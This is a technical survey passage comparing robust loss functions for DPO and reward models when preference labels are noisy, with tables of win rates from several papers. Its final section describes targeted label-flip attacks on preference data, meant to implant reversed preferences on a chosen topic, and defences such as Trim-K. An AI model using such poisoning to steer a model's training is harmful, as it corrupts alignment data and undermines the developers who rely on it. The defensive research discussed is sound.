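Training could also begin with a warm-up phase. Zhang and Sabuncu developed a truncated loss that ignores any example whose label the network gives a probability of 50% or less. They first trained on all examples, for 40 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 of 150 on CIFAR-100, because the truncated loss would ignore almost every example if applied to a new network. DPO would also need a warm-up to use this loss, since every label starts with a probability of exactly 50%.

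A developer could similarly begin with the logistic loss and switch to the sigmoid loss once the model ranks most pairs correctly, because ignoring the labels it contradicts does less harm at that point. The switch would have to come before the model starts memorizing flipped labels. This schedule appears to be untested on preference data.

Training for longer also gives a model with a bounded loss more time to correct its mistakes, but it can weaken the protection against noise. Ou and Zhang trained networks on MNIST with random label errors and a constant learning rate. After enough epochs, the networks trained with mean absolute error fitted the wrong labels, as did those trained with cross entropy.

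## How do these losses perform on preference data?

Researchers usually test these losses by flipping a random share of the labels in a preference dataset and training one model with each loss. Most of the evidence is therefore about random flips added to whatever errors the dataset already contained, and random flips are the case the symmetry proof covers.

### Digits as rewards

Nishimori and colleagues began with a task where the correct ranking is known. They paired images of handwritten digits from MNIST, gave each image a reward equal to its digit, and drew the preference labels from the Bradley-Terry model. They trained a small image network to predict rewards from 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs, then measured how often it scored the larger digit higher on 1,000 new pairs.

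The table shows average accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations of 3 points or less. The second column, calculated for this reference, is the share of training labels that favor the larger digit, assuming all digits are equally common.

| Added flips | Correct training labels | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
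| 10% | 83.1% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 74.9% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.6% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Even the data in the 0% row contain some reversed labels. Under Bradley-Terry, a 3 beats a 2 only 73% of the time, so 8.6% of the labels favor the smaller digit before anyone adds flips.

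The logistic and hinge accuracies stay within about two points of the share of correct labels. We would expect this from a network that has memorized its training labels and ranks a new pair the way the most similar training pair was labeled. With unlimited data, a network trained with the logistic loss would have ranked all ten digits correctly at every flip rate in the table, because the pairs were random. The drop in accuracy therefore probably comes from memorization.

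The sigmoid and ramp losses beat the logistic loss by 10 to 16 points at flip rates of 20% and above, and they do no worse at 0%. Both are still vulnerable to noise, though, and performance with the sigmoid loss falls by 22 points as the flip rate rises from 0% to 40%. Nishimori and colleagues trained every loss for 100 epochs, so it isn't clear how much of the gap early stopping would have closed.

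The unhinged loss does badly even when no labels are flipped, probably because the network's rewards were limited to between −20 and 20. As in the earlier example of limited rewards, the digits 5 to 9 would then tie at the upper limit and 0 to 4 at the lower one. Of the 45 possible pairs of digits, the network would correctly rank the 25 with one digit from each group and guess on the other 20. Its expected accuracy would be 77.8% (calculated for this reference), close to the measured 77.7%.

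### Language models trained for one epoch

Nishimori and colleagues next trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, with the sigmoid loss, the ramp loss and four alternatives. They used 20,000 pairs from either Anthropic's dialogue data (HH) or UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. For 1,024 test examples, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the trained model's answer or a reference answer was more helpful. The table gives average win rates in percent.

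| Dataset and added flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO's loss | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, 0% | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| HH, 20% | 81.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| HH, 30% | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| HH, 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, 0% | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
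| UltraFeedback, 30% | 57.0 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beats DPO in all eight rows, by 1.3 to 2.6 points on HH and 3.0 to 5.8 on UltraFeedback. In t-tests at the 5% level, DPO, cDPO and rDPO are significantly worse than the best loss in every row. ROPO's loss comes much closer, and the sigmoid loss clearly beats it only on UltraFeedback with 30% and 40% flips, by 1.8 and 2.3 points. The ramp loss is less consistent and does no better than DPO on HH with 40% flips.

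The t-tests compare ten rounds of answers generated by the same trained models. They therefore show that the differences aren't due to chance in generating the answers, but not whether the losses would rank in the same order if the models were trained again.

About half of the sigmoid loss's lead over DPO is present without added label flips. This may be because the original labels are noisy, or because the shared β and learning rate suit the sigmoid loss better.

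The result for rDPO is also uncertain. Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate, but it never beat cDPO by more than 1.3 points, even though the two methods are supposed to change DPO's loss in opposite directions. Their printed formula for rDPO has a sign error that would turn it into a rescaled cDPO. However, their printed formula for cDPO is also wrong. Without flips, it would train the model to prefer the rejected responses, but cDPO had an 84.3% win rate in that setting, so the experiments can't have used that formula. The rDPO error may also be only a misprint.

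These figures come from the 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, Nishimori and colleagues claim "competitive or higher performance" compared with existing robust methods when noise is high. That fairly describes the comparison with ROPO's loss, where the results are close.

### How much of ROPO's gain comes from its loss?

Besides changing the loss, the full ROPO method alternates between training the model and removing the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each removed pair, it samples new responses from the model and pairs them with the two original responses, always labelling the original as better. It then adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

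Liang and colleagues report large gains for this combination, especially on Reddit summaries. With 40% of the preference labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries was 75.8% after ROPO and 49.6% after DPO. For Llama-2-7B, the win rates were 79.2% and 35.2%.

Llama's 79.2% is slightly higher than the 78.8% it reached with ROPO and no added flips. The replacement pairs may explain why the flips seem to have done no harm. The pairs' labels don't depend on the annotators, and training on them teaches the model to prefer the dataset's summaries to its own, which is close to what the test measures.

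Liang and colleagues tested the parts of the method by adding them one at a time when training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts, against answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Method | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60% | 86.21% | 82.67% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.19% | 87.58% | 86.34% |
| Loss and filtering | 89.44% | 88.20% | 88.07% |
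| Loss, filtering and new pairs | 91.06% | 88.63% | 87.70% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the loss alone adds 3.7 points to DPO's win rate, filtering adds another 1.7, and the new pairs subtract 0.4. With 20% flipped, the loss adds 1.4 points, filtering 0.6 and the new pairs 0.4. By these figures, the loss contributes about twice as much as filtering at both noise levels, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part.

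Each figure comes from a single run. If we treat the prompts as independent, we calculate that the 3.7-point gain is about twice its standard error, so even the clearest result for the loss is barely statistically significant.

Without added label flips, ROPO's loss alone scores 1.4 points lower than DPO. It may do worse because it gives less weight to correct labels that contradict the model. Differences in training setup could also explain the gap, because Liang and colleagues didn't rerun DPO. They took its 90.60% from the published result for Zephyr-7B-β, which another group had trained with DPO.

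The share of the logistic loss in the mixture mattered little. Liang and colleagues tried three values of α, and smaller values did slightly better on dialogue while larger ones did slightly better on summarization. They suggest that noise hurts summarization more because it is the more objective task.

The ablation doesn't cover the Reddit summaries, where ROPO's lead was largest, so it can't show how much of that lead comes from the loss.

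### Hölder-DPO on clear-cut pairs

Fujisawa and colleagues first tested Hölder-DPO by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier to provide the true rewards. They discarded every pair whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, selected 10,000 of the remaining pairs for training, and flipped 10 to 40% of the labels. Over ten runs per setting, Hölder-DPO had a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate. It also kept improving after the other methods had levelled off.

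Hölder-DPO estimates the share of flipped labels, then flags that share of the pairs, starting with those whose labels have the lowest probability under the model. The table shows how the results with 40% of labels flipped depend on γ. We calculated the last column.

| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Flagged pairs that were flipped | Flipped pairs that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
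| 1 | 0.898 | 25.0% | 64.3% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 23.7% | 92.9% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 30.8% | 89.0% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41.2% | 83.3% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 43.8% | 78.6% | 86% |

The low reward at γ = 1 fits the earlier calculation, in which the loss at that setting reproduces the recorded frequencies, as DPO's loss does. At the default γ = 2, the loss is symmetric and the reward is clearly higher.

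When γ is above 2, a flipped copy of a pair gets less weight than a correct copy. For example, at γ = 6, if the model scores the better response higher by 1, the flipped copy gets 1/55 of the correct copy's weight (our calculation). The model therefore relies more and more on its own ranking. This works well in this experiment, where the discarding step left only pairs with a visible difference in sentiment. On pairs whose responses are close in quality, the same reliance could make early mistakes permanent.

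The next test used Golden HH, a version of HH in which GPT-4's answers replace low-quality responses. Fujisawa and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, with up to 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both models, and with Phi-2 it was the only method to exceed 50%. It also identified the flipped pairs almost perfectly.

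This dataset makes flipped pairs unusually easy to find. If GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer and another model wrote the rejected one, a difference in style may be enough to tell them apart. GPT-4 also judged the answers and may favor those that resemble its own.

Fujisawa and colleagues also trained two larger models on OASST1, a collection of conversations in 35 languages, with 40% of the preference labels flipped. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model. GPT-4 again judged the answers.

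| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO leads DPO by about 5 points in both cases. The data in this test is closer to ordinary preference data than the data in the other two tests, but the table has no error bars.

### Filtering the data and then training with DPO

When Fujisawa and colleagues trained Phi-2 with Hölder-DPO on the original HH data, the method estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. They note that this agrees with earlier reports of substantial noise in the dataset.

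The estimate could be too low or too high. In the sentiment experiment, the same default setting gave an estimate of 24% when the true flip rate was 40%, so it can miss many errors. It can also count close calls as errors, as in the earlier example of a genuine 60/40 choice.

Many of the flagged pairs in HH had prompts that a model would be expected to refuse, such as requests for harmful information. Often, both responses provided the information anyway, and annotators ranked them inconsistently. Here it isn't obvious that one label is correct and the other is a mistake.

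Removing the flagged pairs raised the GPT-4 win rate of every method. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the filtered data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. Fujisawa and colleagues explain that simpler methods can work better once the noise is gone, which fits the theory that bounded losses learn less from correct labels. However, the filtered runs needed a complete Hölder-DPO run first to select their data.

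Liang and colleagues also found that the loss function affects how well a model can filter its own data. They trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries, then looked at the fifth of training pairs with the highest losses. About 60% of these pairs had flipped labels with ROPO's loss, compared with about 34% with DPO's.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proposes learning a weight for each pair, a softer alternative to filtering, which either keeps a pair or drops it. An outer training objective adjusts the weights while the language model learns from the weighted pairs.

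### A likelihood that allows for flips

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test another redescending loss in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They call it UDPO when it replaces DPO's loss and URM when it trains a separate reward model:

−log((exp(z) + a)/(exp(z) + 1)), where a = ε/(1 − ε).

Apart from a constant, this is the loss −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)) from the discussion of efficiency above. It is also closely related to the sigmoid loss. As the assumed flip rate approaches one half, the loss becomes the sigmoid loss times a constant. With an assumed rate of 40%, a flipped copy of a pair never has more than 1.5 times the weight of a correct copy. (We made these comparisons for this reference.)

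Wang and colleagues treat the flip rate as a setting to tune. They prove that assuming too high a rate does no harm, but the proof requires that one response in each pair be certain to win before any flips. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels turns a 90% preference into 74% of the recorded comparisons. The best fit is the correct 90% if the assumed rate is 20%, but rises to 100% if the assumed rate is 40% (our calculation). Setting the rate too high therefore preserves the order but loses the strength of the preference, which the sigmoid loss also does.

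The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, trained on the helpfulness part of HH and on Reddit summaries. GPT-5 judged the trained models' responses against those of the same models before preference training. The table shows the win rates for Llama, without error bars. The α-UDPO version multiplies the loss by a constant so that its largest gradient weight is always 1.

| Method | HH 0% | HH 20% | HH 40% | Summaries 0% | 20% | 40% |
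|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| cDPO | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| α-UDPO | 90.4% | 89.8% | 85.7% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 78.2% |

α-UDPO is far ahead of DPO, but its lead over the best of the other methods is usually about 2 points or less. With 40% flips on the summaries, Dr. DPO beats it by almost 5 points. Even IPO's squared loss, which gives more weight to a pair the more strongly its label contradicts the model, clearly beats DPO. DPO's poor results therefore can't come only from the large weight it gives to contradicted labels.

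On HH, Wang and colleagues found that α-UDPO did best with a high assumed flip rate, whether or not they had added flips. A high assumed rate brings the loss close to the sigmoid loss. This is indirect support for the sigmoid loss from a group that didn't propose it, although they didn't include it in their comparison.

They also trained reward models and used them to choose the best of 20 responses, which depends only on the order of the rewards. With 40% of the labels flipped, the responses chosen by URM beat the original model's default output more often than those chosen by the logistic reward model. The win rates were 72.6% for URM and 69.7% for the logistic model with Llama on HH, and 77.5% and 69.1% on summaries. With Qwen on HH, they were 58.2% and 43.9%, so the responses chosen by the logistic model did worse than the default output.

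Researchers have also applied symmetric losses to the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* adds a reversed form of cross entropy to the reinforcement-learning loss and reports improvements across several tasks and model sizes. This loss addresses misleading scores during reinforcement learning and doesn't change the preference labels, so the results don't show how well a reward model can learn from flipped labels.

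### Tests by other groups

Researchers have more reason to carefully tune a loss they propose than its competitors, so results from other groups are especially useful. The one such test of ROPO's loss is by Nishimori and colleagues, who ran it without filtering or new pairs. The loss beat DPO in all eight of their settings, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. By our calculation from their means and standard deviations, all eight differences are significant at the 5% level, though the same caveat about single training runs applies.

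Dr. DPO beat DPO in both of Fujisawa and colleagues' OASST1 runs and in all twelve of Wang and colleagues' settings on HH and Reddit summaries. These results are evidence for bounded losses, because Dr. DPO's objective has the same optimum as generalized cross entropy, which is bounded. However, Wang and colleagues found almost no difference when they trained two 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, with win rates of 65.8% and 65.4% for one model and 56.5% and 56.3% for the other.

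Comparable outside tests of Hölder-DPO and of the sigmoid loss on its own are harder to find. Wang and colleagues' main comparisons include neither.

### The same baseline scores differently in each paper

Every paper here compares its loss with DPO, and most also include cDPO and rDPO, but these baselines perform very differently across papers. The table shows win rates when 40% of the preference labels are flipped.

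| Experiment | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Best method in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HH | 79.6% | 79.7% | 79.7% | Sigmoid, 82.1% |
| Nishimori and colleagues, same model, UltraFeedback | 55.5% | 54.4% | 55.2% | Sigmoid, 60.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 69.8% | 70.9% | 84.4% | α-UDPO, 85.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, same model, summaries | 56.1% | 57.0% | 77.3% | Dr. DPO, 82.9% |
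| Liang and colleagues, Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 82.7% | 58.9% | 83.2% | Full ROPO, 87.7% |
| Liang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, summaries | 35.2% | 43.0% | 46.0% | Full ROPO, 79.2% |
| Fujisawa and colleagues, NeMo-12B, OASST1 | 60.2% | – | 59.9% | Hölder-DPO, 64.7% |

Scores from different rows aren't directly comparable because the models faced different opponents and judges, so the differences within each row are more informative. rDPO is 21 points better than DPO in one experiment and slightly worse in others. The sigmoid loss leads DPO by at most 5.8 points, which is small compared with this variation. If rDPO had done as well in Nishimori and colleagues' experiment as it did in Wang and colleagues', it would have easily beaten the sigmoid loss.

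The two HH experiments are the most similar, with models of the same size from the same family. Without added flips, DPO's win rates were almost equal, at 84.5% and 85.4%. With 40% flips, DPO lost 5 points in Nishimori and colleagues' experiment and 16 in Wang and colleagues'. This may be because Nishimori and colleagues started with the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so the model may have had less to learn from the preference labels. Tuning may also explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, while Nishimori and colleagues mostly kept them fixed.

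Results on the sentiment task conflict in a similar way. In an experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99 with 40% of the labels flipped. Fujisawa and colleagues modelled their experiment on that one, but rDPO scored lower than Hölder-DPO, which reached 0.94 at its default setting.

Some of the papers treat a gain on data without added label flips as evidence that the original labels were noisy. Liang and colleagues draw this conclusion from ROPO's 16-point lead over DPO on the unaltered Reddit summaries, and Wang and colleagues draw it from URM's gains. But ROPO also trains on new pairs, and any change of loss alters how far training moves the model. A gain on unaltered data could therefore come from these effects or from tolerance of wrong labels.

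All of these experiments used fairly small models, with at most 12 billion parameters. All except the digit and sentiment tasks relied on language models as judges. Nishimori and colleagues asked their judge only which answer was more helpful, although HH also contains comparisons of harmlessness. A model could therefore have scored higher by answering requests that the annotators wanted it to refuse.

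## What if the mistakes are not random?

Most of the experiments so far reversed labels at the same rate for every pair, but real annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Nishimori and colleagues argue that a symmetric loss also handles one kind of uneven noise, in which the error rate depends on whether the better response comes first or second.

### Errors that depend on position

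Let ε₁ be the error rate when the first response is better and ε₂ the rate when the second is better, both below one half. Let π be the share of pairs in which the first response is better. Nishimori and colleagues' Lemma 1 states that every reward has the same expected loss as it would with random flips at rate

πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂.

To prove this, we swap the two responses in a random half of the pairs and reverse the labels of those pairs. The same response still wins in each pair, so the margin and the loss don't change. Afterwards, the better response is equally likely to be in either position, and the error rate is πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂ for both positions. The proof for random flips then seems to apply. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, Nishimori and colleagues again say that asymmetric noise "can be effectively treated as symmetric noise".

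The first step is correct, but the error rate in the second step is an average over all pairs. The proof for random flips requires the same rate for every pair. Swapping responses after the annotators have finished can't change which pairs they got wrong.

Suppose that model A's answer always comes first and is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and that annotators always choose A. The formula gives a flip rate of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 20%, which a symmetric loss should tolerate. But the annotators have mislabelled every pair in which B is better, so the data never show B winning, and a model trained with a symmetric loss learns that A always wins. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their noise model with a similar case, in which an annotator always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. However, the lemma does not cover an error rate of 100%.

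The result can also fail inside that range. Suppose B's answer to a prompt would win 60% of error-free comparisons, A's answer always comes first, and annotators reverse 40% of B's wins but none of A's. The recorded data then show A winning 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the time. The average flip rate is only 24%, but the preference has changed direction. A doesn't even have to come first every time, because more than 65% of the time is enough. (These examples were calculated for this reference.)

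The equivalence does hold if the developer flips a fair coin to decide the order before the annotator sees the responses. Every pair then has the same flip rate, (ε₁ + ε₂)/2, whichever response is better. In the last example this rate is 20%, and B wins 56% of the recorded comparisons.

### A different weight for each pair

If each pair x has its own flip rate ε(x), the calculation for random flips gives an expected loss on the recorded label of

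(1 − 2ε(x))ℓ(z) + Kε(x),

where ℓ(z) is the symmetric loss on the correct label. The last term doesn't depend on the model, so training on the recorded labels is equivalent, on average, to training on correct labels with a weight of 1 − 2ε(x) for each pair. Noisier pairs therefore count less, as noted earlier. A pair with a flip rate of 50% has no weight, and one above 50% has a negative weight, so training pushes it in the wrong direction.

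In the example with 80 wins for A and 20 for B, suppose annotators mislabel 40% of the pairs that B wins and none of the pairs that A wins. Each pair that B wins then counts one fifth as much as a pair that A wins, so B's wins make up 4.8% of the total weight instead of 20%. A flexible model still learns the right order, because every weight is positive. So does any family of models in which some reward ranks all the pairs correctly, because scaling up that reward brings the sigmoid loss close to zero on every pair.

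A more restricted model has to get some pairs wrong to get others right, and the weights affect which ones it gets wrong. Suppose the reward can depend only on length, and all pairs have the same difference in length. The shorter response is better in 60 of 100 pairs, but annotators choose the longer one in 40% of those 60. They label the other 40 pairs correctly. With correct labels for all pairs, the model would learn to prefer shorter responses and rank 60 pairs correctly. With the recorded labels, the 60 pairs have a total weight of 60 × 0.2 = 12, against 40 for the others, so the model learns to prefer longer responses and ranks only 40 pairs correctly.

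The logistic loss fails here too, because the longer response wins 64 of the 100 recorded comparisons. A developer who knew each pair's flip rate could divide its loss by 1 − 2ε(x), which would restore the balance of 60 to 40. This would also multiply the effect of chance errors in the noisiest pairs by five. (We made these calculations for this reference.)

### Errors on close pairs

Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover errors that depend on content, such as when annotators confuse similar responses more often. The data that Im and Li call "uncertain" follow this pattern, since a label drawn from a Bradley-Terry model is least predictable when the two responses have close rewards.

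Errors concentrated on close pairs do less damage than random flips at the same average rate. If half of the pairs are clear and have a 5% error rate, while the other half are close and have 35%, the average is 20%. The sigmoid loss then gives the clear pairs a weight of 0.9 and the close ones 0.3. Most of the lost signal therefore comes from the close pairs, where choosing the wrong response usually does the least harm.

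The logistic loss also works better when errors fall mostly on close pairs. With random flips at 20%, its balance point is 1.39 for every pair. In this example, it is 2.94 for the clear pairs and 0.62 for the close ones, so the margins still show which preferences are strong (our calculations). If most real errors follow this pattern, there is less reason to replace the logistic loss than experiments with random flips suggest.

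However, two responses can look similar but differ in one important fact, such as the dose of a drug. Annotators may often miss this difference, in which case the pairs with the lowest weight are ones that matter.

### A shared preference for length

If annotators share a bias, the flip rate can exceed one half on the pairs it affects. In the test by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, two AI judges preferred a padded answer 91.3% of the time. If we count those choices as errors, a symmetric loss gives such pairs a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.913 = −0.83.

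In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested a similar bias by reversing labels according to response length, so that the data favored shorter responses. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on HH with DPO, Dr. DPO and their own method, Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO). The table shows how often each model ranked test pairs correctly.

| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
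|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

With random flips, Dr. DPO beats DPO at every rate. With length-dependent flips, it is 10 points better than DPO at a 10% flip rate but 5 to 7 points worse at 20% and above, where it ranks fewer than half of the pairs correctly.

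Dr. DPO's objective has the same optimum as generalized cross entropy, so it also exaggerates majorities, which may explain the collapse. Suppose longer responses won half of the original comparisons and every flip reversed one of those wins. If 20% of all labels were flipped, shorter responses would win 70% of the recorded comparisons. A model that used only length would give the shorter response a 70% chance of winning with the logistic loss, 84% with generalized cross entropy at q = 0.5, and 100% with the sigmoid loss (calculated for this reference). An exaggerated preference for short responses can outweigh real differences in quality. Correct labels that favor longer responses then contradict the model's predictions, so a redescending loss gives them little weight. Cho and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their comparison doesn't include a symmetric loss.

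GAPO weights each pair by how far its margin falls when the model's parameters change slightly, rather than by its current margin. For each batch, it temporarily moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. In a run with 20% of labels flipped at random, this only partly separated wrong labels from right ones. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% of the fifth with the highest weights.

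GAPO has the best accuracy in every setting except one, a tie with DPO at 40% length-dependent flips. But it defines the reward differently from the other two methods, as the average log-probability per token with no reference model. Dividing by length may itself reduce a length bias, so the weights may not explain all of GAPO's advantage. The accuracies have no error bars, and DPO's accuracy rises from 51.7% to 54.3% when the flip rate doubles, which suggests that differences of a few points could be due to chance.

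### Learning the weights

A developer who doesn't know the flip rates could try to learn suitable weights during training. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* starts from a noise model in which every pair has two error rates, one for each possible correct label. If response a wins a share q of the recorded comparisons, and labels favoring a and b have weights g_a and g_b, the best margin for a over b under the weighted DPO loss is

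log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g_a/g_b).

The right ratio of weights can therefore cancel the effect of the errors. In the earlier example, A won 64% of the recorded comparisons but should have won 40%. Weighting each label for A 0.375 times as much as each label for B restores the correct share, because 0.64 × 0.375 = 0.24 and 0.24/(0.24 + 0.36) = 40% (our calculation).

In theory, a second dataset with correct labels would be enough to find these weights. The proposed method, PACMR-DPO, doesn't use one. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then adjusts the weights so that the model's confident predictions stay the same for the reworded prompt. This may expose preferences that depend on accidental details of a prompt, but it's unlikely to expose a shared bias. A model that has learned to prefer longer answers will normally still prefer them after the prompt is reworded.

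The experiments used only random flips, so they don't show whether the method can handle uneven errors. Even with random flips, the learned weights were sometimes uninformative. On Reddit summaries with 20% flips, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones, but on HH with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

One of the comparisons is a more useful test of the sigmoid loss. It multiplies the DPO loss by a fixed weight, σ(z), instead of the learned one. The method's update formula treats the weight as a constant during each step, so the pair's gradient weight becomes σ(z)σ(−z). If the fixed version uses the same formula, it is identical to training with the sigmoid loss. The table shows each method's win rate minus its loss rate against DPO, in percentage points, as judged by GPT-5.1. All methods trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch.

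| Method | Summaries 20% | 30% | 40% | HH 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 32.9 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 22.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.4 | 51.8 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 44.0 | 23.6 |
| Fixed weight σ(z) | 44.3 | 53.0 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 20.0 |
| Learned weights | 47.6 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 44.9 | 60.8 | 24.0 |

The fixed weight beats DPO by a wide margin in all six settings and does about as well as Dr. DPO. Learned weights are clearly better in two settings, summaries with 40% flips and HH with 30%.

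### Deliberate flips

An attacker can choose which labels to reverse, so a low average flip rate offers no protection. If 1% of the pairs in a dataset concern one topic and the attacker reverses all of their labels, the average flip rate is 1%, but those pairs have a weight of −1 under a symmetric loss. A flexible model would learn the reversed preferences on that topic and rank everything else correctly.

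Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, design defences for DPO that assume only an upper limit K on the number of reversed labels. The defences rely on a property of the logistic loss. Suppose the model scores the better response higher by m, and let g be the gradient of m. The loss gradient is −σ(−m)g for the correct label and σ(m)g for the reversed one. Reversing the label therefore changes the gradient by

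(σ(m) + σ(−m))g = g,

however confident the model is. Yang and colleagues use a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed text features, so g equals βv, where v is the feature difference between the two responses. The change is then constant throughout training.

A symmetric loss has the same slope at m and −m, so reversing a label reverses the gradient exactly. The size of the change depends on the model's confidence. The table gives the multiples of g, calculated for this reference.

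| Lead of the better response, m | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss, correct label | −0.500 | −0.119 | −0.018 |
| Logistic loss, reversed label | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid loss, correct label | −0.250 | −0.105 | −0.018 |
| Sigmoid loss, reversed label | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| Change | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.035 |

With the sigmoid loss, a reversed label has little effect on a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. But DPO starts with every margin at zero, where the effect is largest, so an attacker who altered the data before training can determine what the model learns first.

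Because the change under the logistic loss is constant, Yang and colleagues can calculate each pair's potential effect, β|v|, before training. This score is the same whichever label the dataset records. Their Trim-K method removes the K pairs with the highest scores, without trying to work out which ones the attacker reversed. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

Trim-K's gradient has a proven limit on how far it can be from the gradient of DPO on the original data. If K of the N pairs are discarded, the limit is the sum of two parts. The first is the error from discarding correct pairs, which is at most 4βK/N. The second is the effect of any reversed labels that remain, which is at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the highest remaining score. By our calculation, the bound on the first part is 1.2β at K/N = 30%, while no single pair's gradient can exceed 2β, so the general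 guarantee is loose when the attack is large.

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with 48,000 labels reversed. The measure was the KL divergence between each resulting model and one trained with DPO on the original labels, so lower values are better. When the attack targeted the pairs with the highest scores, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack favours Trim-K, which removes exactly the kind of pair that the attacker reversed.

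Trim-K helped much less against an attack that chose labels to steer the model towards a particular target. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which gave a divergence of 0.130. Adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.118. In tests with fewer reversed labels, the defences could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee also fails if K is too low, and setting K too high discards more correct data.
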